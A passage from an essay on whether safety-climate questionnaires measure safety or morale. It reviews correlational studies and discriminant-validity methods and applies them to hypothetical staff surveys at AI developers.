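Clarke's *An integrative model of safety climate* (2010) also pooled earlier studies and found that employees' perceptions of their organisation were significantly associated with safety climate. In her model, job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation accounted for part of the link between safety climate and safe behaviour. If the model is right, safety scores predict safe behaviour partly through morale.

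Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, offer some evidence that safety scores and morale differ. They pooled 90 studies and grouped job satisfaction and commitment together as "job attitudes". After adjusting for random error, they found that individuals' perceptions of safety climate correlated with safe behaviour at 0.49, compared with only 0.25 for job attitudes. If the two measures captured the same thing, the correlations should be roughly equal. However, the job attitudes figure is based on just four samples with 924 people, and many of the studies relied on employees to report their own behaviour. Employees who have just praised their company's safety may be inclined to describe their own behaviour as safe too.

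Christian and colleagues' definitions also overlap somewhat with morale. They applied James and James's idea of a single "good for me" judgement to safety climate, and they listed "perceived organizational support" as an example of management commitment to safety. A safety score based on definitions this broad would correlate with morale even if nobody's answers were biased.

### The main correlations together

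The figures in this table are not corrected for random error in the questionnaires. Where a study measured safety on several scales or in several periods, the table gives the range.

| Study | Sample | Safety score compared with | Level | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugherty Biddison and colleagues | More than 50 hospital units | Engagement | Unit | 0.43 to 0.69 |
| Geczik and colleagues | 269 and 168 fire departments | Job satisfaction | Unit | 0.54 to 0.69 |
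| Geczik and colleagues | 269 and 168 fire departments | Engagement | Unit | 0.21 to 0.53 |
| Geczik and colleagues | 19,645 and 15,112 people | Job satisfaction | Person | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| Geczik and colleagues | 19,645 and 15,112 people | Engagement | Person | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| *Shaping a positive occupational safety climate in general practice teams* | Staff in doctors' practices | Job satisfaction | Person | 0.52 |
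| Hahn and Murphy | 1,284 people at nuclear sites | Involvement | Person | 0.36 |
| Hahn and Murphy | 1,284 people at nuclear sites | Communication | Person | 0.49 |
| He and colleagues | 32,694 people in 22 samples | General organisational climate | Person | 0.52 |
| He and colleagues | 543 groups in 5 samples | General organisational climate | Unit | 0.51 |

### Why averages often correlate more strongly than individuals do

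Researchers can correlate safety ratings with satisfaction across individuals, to test whether satisfied people give higher ratings, or across units, to test whether units with satisfied staff have higher average ratings. The correlation is usually higher across units, because averaging cancels out many of the quirks of individual respondents and leaves what the members of a unit have in common.

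To see how this works, let *b* be the share of the variation in scores that lies between units, and assume it is the same for safety and morale. Let *B* be the correlation between the units' true averages, *W* the correlation among colleagues within a unit, and *n* the number of respondents per unit. Then:

- Correlation between individuals = *bB* + (1 − *b*)*W*
- Correlation between unit averages = [*bB* + (1 − *b*)*W*/*n*] ÷ [*b* + (1 − *b*)/*n*]

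In the grocery chain they studied, Kath and colleagues found that *b* was 0.16 for ratings of how freely staff could raise safety matters with their manager. So although members of a workgroup mostly gave similar answers, 84% of the variation was between people in the same group. If *B* were 0.8 and *W* were 0.3, the correlation across individuals would be 0.38. The correlation between unit averages would be 0.48 with three respondents per unit and 0.74 with 40, roughly the number per unit in the Johns Hopkins study. The same opinions can therefore produce a modest correlation or a high one, depending on how many the researcher averages together.

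This only happens if *B* is larger than *W*. If the two are equal, averaging makes no difference. He and colleagues found nearly equal correlations, 0.52 for individuals and 0.51 for groups, but the group figure rests on only five samples, so they could easily have missed a real difference between the levels. In the fire departments, averaging raised the correlation between supervisor support and job satisfaction from 0.43 to 0.62 in the earlier wave but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.54 in the later one.

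If *W* really is about as large as *B*, that is slightly worrying for safety scores. Colleagues in the same unit mostly share a manager and safety practices, so if those who like the workplace more also rate its safety higher, differences between units can't explain the pattern. The colleagues may have had different experiences, perhaps because one works nights or saw an accident that the other missed. Otherwise, their general opinion of the workplace is probably affecting their safety ratings.

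Comparisons between AI developers would use company-wide averages, and there are too few companies to estimate a correlation precisely. If six developers ran both surveys and their averages correlated at 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.95. Researchers could learn much more by comparing teams within a company, but the results might not hold for comparisons between companies.

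### What correlations of this size imply

Safety and morale scores correlate too strongly to be treated as independent pieces of good news, but too weakly for one to replace the other. If both scores follow a bell curve, a hospital unit whose engagement is one standard deviation above average is at about the 84th percentile. A correlation of 0.43 would give that unit a 68% chance of an above-average safety score, and a correlation of 0.69 would give it an 83% chance. So between about a sixth and a third of units with engagement this high would still score below average on safety, evidently because staff sometimes like their work but rate its safety poorly.

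Firefighters and grocery workers were mostly rating their own safety, but the Johns Hopkins hospital surveys covered the safety of patients, and the correlations with morale were about as high. Nurses care about their patients and may well be miserable in a unit that harms them. But the overlap with morale doesn't depend on staff being at risk themselves, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear at an AI developer, where most of the people at risk would be outsiders.

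## How much of a safety questionnaire is about safety?

Some safety questionnaires include statements about morale, so their scores would correlate with morale even if everyone answered accurately. Unlike a halo effect, this overlap is visible in the questions themselves.

### What researchers have asked in the name of safety

Before writing their cross-industry questionnaire, Beus and colleagues found 67 questionnaires that other researchers had used and obtained 62 of them, which contained 1,504 statements. Three members of the team then compared each statement with the definition of safety climate as the perceived priority of safety. They rejected the 570 statements (38%) that didn't fit it.

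One rejected item was "My supervisor checks on my work very carefully". A supervisor might do this to catch hazards or spelling mistakes, and some employees would call it care while others would call it hovering. Another was "I regularly contribute to our safety efforts", which describes the respondent instead of the workgroup. "Safety is not the responsibility of only one individual worker" is a belief about how things should be, and people can hold it in a very dangerous workplace.

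We can't conclude that 38% of safety questions are about morale, because Beus and colleagues don't say how many statements failed for each reason, and many of the rejected statements were about safety in some other sense. But the count shows how loosely researchers have used the term "safety climate". Two companies could both publish a "safety climate score" after asking their staff about quite different things.

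The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, badly written or suited to only one industry, which left 133. They then used survey data to cut these to 30. All but one of the 30 contain the word "safe", "safety" or "unsafe", and the exception is about checking equipment for faults. Judged by wording alone, the questionnaire is clearly about safety.

Beus and colleagues compared the questionnaire's scores with those from another safety climate questionnaire (a correlation of 0.81 across 64 workgroups), with safety behaviour, and with incidents and injuries. They report no comparison with job satisfaction, engagement or general organisational climate, so they did not test the most obvious rival explanation for a high score, which is that it reflects morale.

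Seventeen of the questionnaire's 30 statements mention the respondent's supervisor. Safety scores are closely related to how well people get on with their supervisor, as He and colleagues found, so getting on well or badly with a supervisor could affect many of the answers that make up the score.

At one petrochemical company, workgroups' ratings of their supervisor's commitment to safety correlated at only −0.12 with recorded incidents in the six months before the survey, and at −0.10 with those in the six months after. For ratings of safety equipment and housekeeping, the correlations were −0.38 and −0.32. Perhaps people's feelings about their supervisor influence how they rate the supervisor's commitment, but have less effect on whether they say that unsafe conditions get fixed.

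But this may be because the company counted equipment failures as incidents, which made questions about equipment more likely to predict them. An earlier review by the same group also found that perceived management commitment was the most consistent predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30, and one company's records are not enough to overturn that finding.

As with Hahn and Murphy's scale, people who agree with every statement get the highest score. In an online sample, Beus and colleagues included five statements that any attentive person should reject, such as "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property". They discarded 943 of the 1,505 respondents for failing to disagree with enough of them. The respondents were filling in a long form for a $10 gift card, and employees may take more care over a survey about their own workplace. Still, people who barely read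 the questions can get high scores.

### Off-topic questions and past injuries

That earlier review, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), pooled studies that compared safety climate with injuries, and tested whether off-topic questions matter. Four experts read 29 questionnaires without knowing who had written them, and estimated what share of each was about something other than safety policies, procedures and practices.

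The researchers expected off-topic questions to add noise and so weaken the link between safety scores and injuries. For injuries that had happened before the survey, they found the opposite:

| Link studied | Results analysed | Average off-topic share | Effect of more off-topic content (beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past injuries and individuals' scores | 28 | 21% | −0.16 |
| Past injuries and groups' scores | 9 | 28% | −0.71 |
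| Groups' scores and later injuries | 10 | 4% | Not statistically significant |

Among groups, a higher off-topic share went with a stronger link between low safety scores and injuries. When the share was one standard deviation (18 percentage points) higher, the correlation between safety scores and injuries was 0.71 standard deviations more negative (beta = −0.71). For later injuries, the article gives the beta as −0.07 in the text and −0.19 in a table, but it was not significant either way.

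Workers' general opinion of their employer could produce this pattern. Suppose a machine injures a colleague and the whole team becomes angry at the company. They will rate it lower both on safety and on whether it appreciates its staff. A questionnaire with both kinds of question would pick up more of their anger, so its scores would be more closely related to past injuries without predicting future ones any better.

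Beus and colleagues did not test this idea and had a simpler explanation. Half of the questionnaires with any off-topic content asked how risky the job was. People in dangerous jobs get injured more often and also say their jobs are dangerous, so these questions strengthen the correlation with injuries regardless of what people think of their employer. The correlation between past injuries and ratings of job risk was −0.47 among groups, compared with −0.29 for safety climate overall.

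Some of the off-topic questions, such as those about job commitment and appreciation of employees, were closer to morale, but there were too few results to analyse them separately. Questions about supervisors' competence count slightly against the general-impression reading. If injuries had led people to rate everything lower, groups with more injuries should have rated their supervisors as less competent, but they rated them as slightly more competent, though this finding rests on only two results.

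The beta of −0.71 is also shaky, because the researchers used just nine results to estimate both it and the effect of a second variable (how much of safety climate each questionnaire left out). The contrast with later injuries may mean little, since the questionnaires in those studies had hardly any off-topic content.

Even so, the review contains a useful warning that a company choosing the questionnaire most closely related to its past accidents might well pick one that is less purely about safety.

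### Hospital surveys that include morale on purpose

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire has six scales, one of which is job satisfaction. *A dissonant scale* (Taylor and Pandian, 2013) lists its statements and labels this scale "Morale or job satisfaction". Staff rate how far they agree with statements such as "I like my job" and "Morale in this clinical area is high". The other scales cover teamwork, safety climate, hospital management, working conditions and stress recognition.

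Only 8 of the 31 statements in that list contain the word "safe", "safety" or "error". Others are also relevant, because staffing levels and being able to speak up about patient care affect safety. But even the "safety climate" scale includes "I receive appropriate feedback about my performance", which would fit into any staff survey.

The designers included morale deliberately. In *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (2006), Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues describe adapting the survey from one for airline crews and writing new statements on four themes, including organisational climate. In pilot studies, answers on that theme split into three groups: job satisfaction, management and working conditions. Sexton and colleagues kept all three because they thought organisational climate affects how well risks are managed.

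This is a reasonable choice for a hospital that wants to know where trouble might start. Exhausted, resentful nurses may be a hazard to patients even if everyone on the ward takes safety seriously. The problem comes when someone adds up the scales and calls the total a safety score. *Determining the psychometric properties of safety attitudes questionnaire in NICUs*, a 2023 study of newborn intensive care units, treats a total above 75 out of 100 as a positive attitude to patient safety. Suppose a hospital applied that rule to a version with 30 statements, five of them about job satisfaction. Staff who averaged 72 on the other 25 statements would fall short on those alone, but an average of 95 on job satisfaction would raise their total to about 76.

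The stress recognition scale measures whether people accept that pressure and tiredness affect their work, with statements such as "I am less effective at work when fatigued". Taylor and Pandian compared the scales in two sets of hospital data, with 1,406 and 902 respondents, and found that stress recognition was almost unrelated to the others. Its correlations with them were between −0.17 and 0.03, while safety climate correlated with job satisfaction at 0.75 and 0.64.

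They then calculated how strongly each scale was related to what all six had in common. In the larger dataset the figure was 0.86 for safety climate, 0.86 for job satisfaction and −0.19 for stress recognition. Taylor and Pandian concluded that stress recognition is not part of safety climate and that hospitals should leave it out of overall scores.

By the same reasoning, "I like my job" belongs in a safety score about as much as "Medical errors are handled appropriately in this clinical area" does. The scales other than stress recognition could all reflect safety climate, but they could equally all reflect staff's general opinion of their workplace. Stress recognition would differ from them either way, because it asks people about themselves and not about the hospital.

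The odd scale is informative about another explanation. People answer it on the same form, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so a habit of agreeing with everything should have made it correlate positively with the other five scales. It didn't, which suggests that this habit explains little of the strong correlation between safety climate and job satisfaction. (A real negative relationship could have cancelled out the effect, but that would be quite a coincidence.)

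Researchers disagree about which answers to the stress questions are good. The scale's designers wanted staff to recognise the effects of stress. But *Revelation of the mediation role of moral sensitivity on safety attitude*, a 2025 study of critical care nurses, scored the scale in reverse, so nurses who denied that fatigue affected them got better scores for their attitude to safety.

### SCORE and the firefighters' survey

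*How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations* (Bethune, Ball and colleagues, 2023) describes SCORE as the updated version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire. The name stands for Safety, Communication, Operational Reliability, and Engagement, so the survey openly combines safety and morale.

In *Internationally trained nurses and host nurses' perceptions of safety culture*, Roth, Berger and colleagues (2021) used a German version of the questionnaire with sections called "Safety Culture Domains" and "Engagement Assessment Tool". The engagement section covers workload, participation in decisions, and opportunities for growth and advancement. Surprisingly, the safety section includes a scale of personal burnout, with statements such as "I feel frustrated by my job", so a nurse who is fed up with her job would report it under safety culture.

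SCORE reports each scale separately, so readers can distinguish burnout from safety climate, but the two are closely related. In *The Psychological Safety Scale of the Safety, Communication, Operational, Reliability, and Engagement (SCORE) Survey*, Adair, Heath and colleagues (2022) compared 396 work settings in an American health system. Settings with better safety climates tended to have less emotional exhaustion, with a correlation of −0.66.

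Adair and colleagues also tested a measure of psychological safety, meaning the belief that one can voice concerns without much fear of punishment or ridicule. It consists of six statements, three from SCORE's teamwork scale and three from its safety climate scale. The measure correlated with safety climate at 0.87, but they acknowledge that the shared statements make a high correlation likely.

The survey of American firefighters has also grown in this direction. *A descriptive analysis of the Fire service Organizational Culture of Safety (FOCUS)* (2026) reports its latest wave. The two safety scales still have 14 statements between them, but the heading "Safety climate & leadership" now also covers six other scales, one of which has 15 statements about whether the department is inclusive. An inclusive department may well be safer, since people who feel excluded are less likely to speak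 up. But averaging all the statements under that heading would give inclusion more weight than the two safety scales together.

### Mission and near-safety questions in an engagement survey

Engagement surveys also overlap with safety questionnaires. The polling company Gallup sells a widely used 12-statement engagement survey, the Q12. According to Gallup's *Brief Guide Q12* (2023), the eighth statement is "The mission or purpose of my company makes me feel my job is important."

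This statement combines mission enthusiasm with morale. An accountant at an AI developer who thinks the company's work is vital but her own job is trivial should disagree with it. The statement also leaves out half of mission enthusiasm, because it doesn't cover whether this company is the right one to pursue the mission. Even so, an AI developer that used the Q12 would be measuring some mission enthusiasm and calling it engagement. The effect on the total is small because this is only one of twelve statements, but an analyst who wants to separate morale from mission enthusiasm should remove it.

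None of the statements in Gallup's published list is about safety, but several closely resemble statements from the cross-industry safety questionnaire:

| Safety statement (Beus and colleagues) | Engagement statement (Gallup) |
|---|---|
| "My supervisor values employees' ideas about improving safety" | "At work, my opinions seem to count" |
| "My supervisor praises safe work behavior" | "I have received recognition or praise for doing good work" |
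| "My co-workers are committed to safety improvement" | "My associates or fellow employees are committed to doing quality work" |

In each row, the safety statement is roughly the engagement statement with safety added. Accurate answers to the two could correlate because good management improves both safety and engagement, but answers could also correlate because respondents read quickly and miss the one word that differs. Even removing off-topic statements as thoroughly as Beus and colleagues did can therefore solve only part of the problem.

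### Five statements for an AI developer

The same kind of reading works for a survey that nobody has sent out yet. Imagine three changes at an AI developer: managers start overriding bad test results, people stop enjoying their work, or staff lose faith in the company's purpose. A statement is about safety if only the first change should alter an honest, well-informed answer. It is about morale if only the second should, and about mission if only the third should. Here are five statements that such a survey might plausibly include:

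| Statement | What it is about |
|---|---|
| "When a safety test goes badly, we delay the launch until we understand why." | Safety |
| "I feel comfortable raising safety concerns with my manager." | Mixed: safety and morale |
| "I am proud of how this company handles the risks of AI." | Mixed: safety, morale and mission |
| "The world is safer because this company builds advanced AI." | Mission |
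| "This is a good place to work." | Morale |

The first statement describes what happens when safety competes with speed, which is the right thing to ask about, although a halo effect could still influence the answers.

The second resembles the European Union's Code of Practice example, which may partly reflect whether staff like their managers. A friendly manager can listen to every concern and still go ahead with a launch.

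The pride in the third statement could come from careful testing, loyalty to colleagues or belief in the company's purpose. The fourth statement contains the word "safer" but isn't about how the company makes decisions. An engineer who thinks her company's testing is careless could still agree with it if she expects rivals to be worse. The last statement comes word for word from the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, where it would count towards the total score.

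Suppose one lab launches its models despite bad test results, but its staff are happy and believe in the mission. They give 2 out of 5 to the first statement and 5 to each of the other four. A second lab waits for the tests before launching, but its staff are tired. They give 5 to the first statement, 4 to each of the next three, and 3 to "This is a good place to work". If both labs report the average as their safety score, the first gets 4.4 and the second gets 4.0.

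## How can analysts tell whether two correlated scores measure different things?

Because of the halo effect, even a questionnaire with only safety statements could be measuring morale. Analysts look for signs of this in the correlations between individual statements. If staff distinguish safety from morale, their answers to two safety statements should correlate more strongly than their answers to a safety statement and a morale statement.

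A hypothetical survey has six statements about safety and six about morale. Any two statements on the same topic correlate at 0.52, while a safety statement and a morale statement correlate at only 0.36. Averaging six answers cancels out some of the noise, so the overall safety and morale scores correlate more strongly, at 0.60. Each score has a reliability of 0.87. This survey passes all the usual tests of whether it measures two things, yet on one reasonable reading, more than two-thirds of the reliable variation in its safety score isn't specific to safety.

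### Correcting for noise

Random error weakens correlations, so two bad questionnaires can look distinct simply because both are noisy. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, therefore define discriminant validity in terms of the correlation that remains after correcting for measurement error. Two measures have it if that correlation is low enough for us to regard them as measuring different things. The usual correction is:

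corrected correlation = *r* ÷ √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Among Hahn and Murphy's nuclear workers, safety climate and job involvement correlated at 0.36. If we take the reliabilities of the two measures as 0.87 and 0.73, the square root of their product is 0.80, and dividing 0.36 by 0.80 gives a corrected correlation of 0.45. Correcting the imaginary survey's correlation for its own reliabilities raises it from 0.60 to 0.69.

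Correcting for noise can change which scales look most closely related. *Assessing the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ), German language version*, a study in Swiss university hospitals, compared the scales of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire with a separate questionnaire about safety. The safety climate scale had the highest correlation with it (0.62), followed by perceptions of management (0.59) and job satisfaction (0.58). But the scales weren't equally reliable, and correcting for noise in them raises the correlations to about 0.9 for perceptions of management, 0.71 for safety climate and 0.65 for job satisfaction. The researchers had predicted strong correlations for every scale except stress recognition, and the results matched, but by that standard job satisfaction also counts as a measure of safety.

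The figure for management is uncertain because that scale had a reliability of only 0.44. When reliability is low, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the corrected correlation, which can come out above 1.

More seriously, the correction removes only random error. A halo effect makes people's answers consistent, and the usual formulas count consistency as reliability, so the correction removes none of the effect. It also doesn't remove the effect of a good mood on the day of the survey if the analyst estimated reliability from a single sitting. A corrected correlation therefore doesn't show why two sets of answers go together.

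### Why nearly everything passes a cutoff of 0.85

Researchers don't agree on how high a correlation can be before two scores no longer count as separate measures. Rönkkö and Cho found that researchers generally see a problem above 0.9 and no problem below 0.8. For example, one team saw a problem when job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation correlated at 0.91, while another saw none when they correlated at 0.78. Researchers disagree about values between 0.8 and 0.9, and some methodologists recommend a cutoff of 0.85.

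That may be reasonable for corrected correlations, but it's far too lenient for uncorrected ones. *Measuring Patient Safety Climate in Acute Stroke Therapy* reports the reliabilities and correlations of six scales from the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire. The table below adds the correlation we would expect if both scales in a pair measured exactly the same thing, which is the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

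| Pair of scales | Reported correlation | Expected if the scales measured the same thing | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork climate and safety climate | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Teamwork climate and job satisfaction | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Safety climate and working conditions | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Safety climate and perceptions of management | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Safety climate and job satisfaction | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

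A cutoff of 0.85 is too lenient for the reported correlations, because measurement error would be expected to keep even two scales that measured the same thing from correlating above 0.83. All 15 possible pairs fall below the cutoff. After correction for that error, teamwork climate and safety climate correlate at 0.94, so staff barely distinguished between them. The corrected correlation between safety climate and job satisfaction is still well below 0.85.

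The same study found that a model with six separate factors fitted the answers well. A model that allows two factors to correlate can fit very well even when they correlate at 0.94, so this result doesn't show that the questionnaire measures six different things. Rönkkö and Cho warn that the fit of a single model doesn't show whether its factors are distinct.

### The Fornell-Larcker criterion and the HTMT ratio

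A factor is a hidden quantity that could explain why a group of answers correlate, and a statement's loading is its correlation with that factor. In the imaginary survey, every safety statement could load at 0.72 on a safety factor. Any two of them would then correlate at 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.52, which matches the survey. The morale statements could load on a morale factor in the same way, and the two factors would correlate at 0.69.

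Claes Fornell and David Larcker proposed in 1981 that two scales are distinct if each factor explains a larger share of the variation in its own statements than in the other factor. To check this, an analyst squares the statements' loadings and averages the squares within each scale. Both averages should be higher than the squared correlation between the factors. The imaginary survey passes narrowly, with an average of 0.52 against a squared correlation of 0.48.

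Rönkkö and Cho give two examples of how this can go wrong, shown here below the imaginary survey:

| Loading of every statement | Average squared loading | Correlation between factors | Squared correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.48 | Pass |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.56 | Fail |
| 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 | Pass |

The factors in the last row are almost the same but pass because their statements contain little noise, while the much more distinct factors in the middle row fail because their statements are noisier. The result therefore depends on the quality of individual statements as well as on how distinct the scales are. In practice, researchers often make the criterion too lenient by squaring the uncorrected correlation between the scores. In the imaginary survey, they would compare 0.52 with 0.36, and the scales would pass easily.

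Another popular test is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which Henseler and colleagues introduced in 2015. It is the average correlation between statements from different scales divided by the average correlation between statements from the same scale. (If the two scales have different averages, the divisor is the square root of their product.) In the imaginary survey, the ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 0.69.

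This equals the corrected correlation because, as Rönkkö and Cho proved, HTMT is the old correction for unreliability combined with a particular estimate of reliability. It therefore can't detect halo effects either. That estimate also assumes that all statements on a scale are equally good, which can make the ratio too high. In simulations with three statements per scale, with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, two factors with a true correlation of 0.80 had an average HTMT of 0.88. *HTMT2 an improved criterion for assessing discriminant validity* presents a version with less of this bias, but it works only if all the statements correlate positively.

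### One factor or two?

Analysts can also check whether one factor explains the answers as well as two do. A one-factor model assumes that safety and morale statements measure the same thing. In the imaginary survey, it would predict much the same correlation for every pair of statements, perhaps 0.43, which is too low for statements on the same topic and too high for statements on different topics. A two-factor model predicts both correlations accurately.

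Sawhney, Sinclair and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a difficult case in *One Climate or Many*. They wrote 13 statements about safety, then adapted them to cover employees' health and stress prevention. One statement was that top management shows a high level of commitment to workplace safety, and its two counterparts were about employee health and reducing stress. If people were only reporting their opinion of top management, they should have answered all three in much the same way.

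The researchers tested this with 1,032 American workers from an online platform, after removing 92 people who failed attention checks. A model with separate overall factors for safety, health and stress fitted better than a model that combined them into one. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is the best possible value, was 0.91 for three factors and 0.85 for one. So the workers distinguished between the topics to some extent. But safety correlated at 0.69 with both health and stress prevention, and health and stress prevention correlated at 0.85 with each other.

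A second sample of 268 firefighters gives less reason for confidence that the two scores measure different things. Their safety scores correlated at 0.82 with their health scores, or 0.86 after correction. A month later, they reported how well they followed safety procedures, and these reports correlated at 0.26 with the safety scores and 0.25 with the health scores. The safety questions formed a separate factor, but they were about as closely related to reported safe behaviour as questions about diet, exercise and general health.

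None of the factor models included morale. In the later survey, the firefighters also answered questions about engagement, and their answers correlated with their safety scores at only 0.20. The month between surveys would have reduced the effect of passing moods, but 172 of the original 440 respondents had dropped out by then and may have differed from those who stayed.

The study's most direct evidence that the safety scale measures more than whether people have a supportive boss comes from 53 students with jobs. Their safety scores correlated at 0.90 and 0.80 with two scales from an established safety questionnaire, but at only 0.22 with how well their managers supported work-family balance. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from about −0.05 to 0.46, but even its upper end is well below the other two correlations.

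Comparing models is less informative in large surveys because it tests only whether two factors are exactly the same. With enough respondents, an analyst can show that two factors differ even when they correlate at 0.98. Yet this was the most common test in Rönkkö and Cho's review of three leading journals, where 52 of the 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity compared their model with one that had fewer factors. All 105 treated distinctness as a yes-or-no question rather than a matter of degree.

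### Rönkkö and Cho's guideline

Rönkkö and Cho recommend estimating the correlation between the two factors directly, along with its 95% confidence interval. They then classify the result by the upper end of the interval:

| Upper end of the interval | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No problem |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to just under 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or more | Severe problem |

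Judging by the upper end of the interval prevents a small survey from passing just because its results are imprecise. If 1,000 people answered the imaginary survey, the interval around 0.69 would end at roughly 0.74, which counts as no problem. With 50 people, it would end at roughly 0.87, which counts as a marginal problem. An AI developer comparing the averages of 50 teams would face similar uncertainty, even if thousands of employees had responded.

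A result of "No problem" means only that the analyst found no evidence of a problem. Two factors that correlate at 0.79 share 62% of their variation, which is a lot if a regulator wants to learn about safety from one of them.

Rönkkö and Cho also warn against relying on the numbers alone. Sex and gender identity can correlate at more than 0.99 in a population and still be different things. They also describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. The readings correlate at about 0.45, even though both thermometers measure temperature.

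A high correlation may also come from which people or companies were studied. If a study included only blonde men and dark-haired women, it couldn't separate the effects of hair colour and sex. Similarly, if every careful team in a survey is happy and every careless one is unhappy, no statistical method can separate safety from morale until the analyst finds some teams that are happy but careless.

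Mixed statements, such as "I feel comfortable raising safety concerns with my manager", cause a further problem. A simple model assigns them to safety alone, which makes the two factors look more alike than they are. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, the true correlation between two factors was 0.70. The average estimate rose to 0.82 when a third of the statements on one scale also reflected the other factor, and to 0.89 when two-thirds did. Allowing for the overlap in the model brought the estimates back to about 0.70. Some apparent failures to separate safety from morale may therefore reflect badly chosen statements rather than an inability to tell the two apart.

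### Splitting a safety score into parts

A test of distinctness can show that safety and morale scores are not the same, but a regulator may also want to know how much of the safety score is specific to safety. A bifactor model is one way to estimate this. It assumes that each answer reflects a general factor behind all the answers in the survey, a specific factor for the statement's topic, and noise. It also assumes that all these factors are uncorrelated with one another.

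Suppose each of the six safety statements in the imaginary survey has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on a safety factor. Squaring a loading gives that factor's share of the variation in answers to one statement, so the general factor accounts for 36% and the safety factor for 16%. The remaining 48% is noise or variation specific to that statement.

Adding up the six answers changes the shares of variance. The general factor affects all six in the same direction, so its loadings add up to 3.6 before we square them. The noise differs from answer to answer and partly cancels out.

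| Source of variation | In one answer | In the sum of six answers | Share of the safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 0.36 | (6 × 0.6)² = 12.96 | 60% |
| Safety factor | 0.16 | (6 × 0.4)² = 5.76 | 27% |
| Noise | 0.48 | 6 × 0.48 = 2.88 | 13% |
| Total | 1.00 | 21.60 | 100% |

The general factor and the safety factor together account for 87% of the variation in the safety score, which is its total reliability, but the safety factor alone accounts for only 27%. If the morale statements load on the general factor and their own morale factor as strongly as the safety statements load on the general and safety factors, the model reproduces every correlation in the imaginary survey. So a safety score can be highly reliable and pass the tests of distinctness even if the general factor accounts for most of its variation.

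A higher-order model describes the same idea in two steps. Each safety statement reflects a safety factor, which partly reflects the general factor. In this example, the statements load 0.72 on the safety factor, and the safety factor loads 0.83 on the general factor. Multiplying these loadings gives 0.60, the general loading in the bifactor model. The part of the safety factor that the general factor doesn't explain has a weight of 0.55, and multiplying that by 0.72 gives the specific loading of 0.40.

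The models differ when some statements are more specific to safety than others. "We delay the launch when a safety test goes badly" might have a low general loading and a high safety loading, while "My manager cares about safety" might have the reverse. A bifactor model can allow for this, but in a higher-order model the general factor affects the statements only through the safety factor, so the ratio of general to specific influence must be the same for every statement.

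### Why two topics are not enough

The figure of 27% depends on an assumption that the general factor affects safety and morale statements equally. The correlations in the imaginary survey don't require this. They fit the following interpretations equally well:

| Assumption | General share of the safety score | Safety-specific share |
|---|---|---|
| The general factor affects both topics equally | 60% | 27% |
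| The general factor is simply morale | 42% | 45% |
| The general factor is simply whatever the safety statements have in common | 87% | 0% |

An analyst could therefore use the same answers to report either that almost half of the safety score is specific to safety or that none of it is. The result depends on the analyst's assumptions, so readers need to know them to interpret it.

Adding a third topic helps, especially if it has little to do with safety or management. Suppose the survey also asks about the canteen, and a canteen statement correlates at 0.15 with a safety statement and 0.20 with a morale statement. If the general factor is the only reason why the three topics correlate, we can work out its share of a single safety answer:

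(safety–morale correlation × safety–canteen correlation) ÷ morale–canteen correlation = (0.36 × 0.15) ÷ 0.20 = 0.27

For the whole safety score, this calculation gives a general share of 45% and a safety-specific share of 42%. But good management might improve safety and morale without improving the canteen. That would raise the safety–morale correlation for a reason other than the general factor, and the calculation would overstate the general share.

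Questionnaires that ask only about safety are even less informative. Beus and colleagues found that one overarching factor explained the different parts of their cross-industry questionnaire, both for individuals and workgroups. *Bifactor modeling assessment of a safety climate index* used a bifactor model to reduce a longer survey to a single index. These results support reporting one overall score, but they can't show whether that score reflects safety or a general opinion of the workplace, because either could produce an overarching factor. If the imaginary survey contained only its six safety statements, a single factor would explain their correlations perfectly, and the analyst couldn't divide it into general and safety-specific parts.

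### A bifactor study that included morale

In *The safety attitudes questionnaire for out-of-hours service in primary healthcare*, Mesarić, Šimić and colleagues (2020) split the variance in a survey that covered both safety and morale. They sent a Croatian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire to 358 out-of-hours primary care workers, mostly doctors, and received 185 replies. The 62 statements included "I like my job" and "Morale in this office is high". They analysed 37 of the statements, after removing those that many people marked "not applicable" or that fitted poorly with the rest.

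They fitted a higher-order model and converted it into bifactor form, much as in the worked example. The model had a general factor and five specific ones. The largest specific factor, which they called organisation climate, combined statements about safety climate, job satisfaction and management. The score for these statements had a total reliability of 0.91, with 0.56 from the general factor and 0.35 from the specific one, similar proportions to those in the imaginary survey.

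But the 0.35 isn't safety-specific variance, because statements about safety still grouped with statements about liking one's job and approving of management after the researchers separated out the general factor. Removing that factor from this survey would leave a score that still mixed safety with morale.

Mesarić and colleagues interpreted the general factor as an overall attitude to patient safety, but it could equally be an overall opinion of the workplace, since the survey asked about both. The factor contributed little to the scores for stress recognition (0.13) and workload (0.16). As in Taylor and Pandian's data, this makes it less likely that the factor reflects a habit of agreeing with everything.

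The study is small for an analysis of 37 statements, so the same groupings might not appear in another sample. The researchers also removed the statements that had least in common with the others, which may have made the general factor look stronger. Still, the result is a reason for analysts to check what a specific factor contains before calling it safety.

### Modelling organisational and safety climate together

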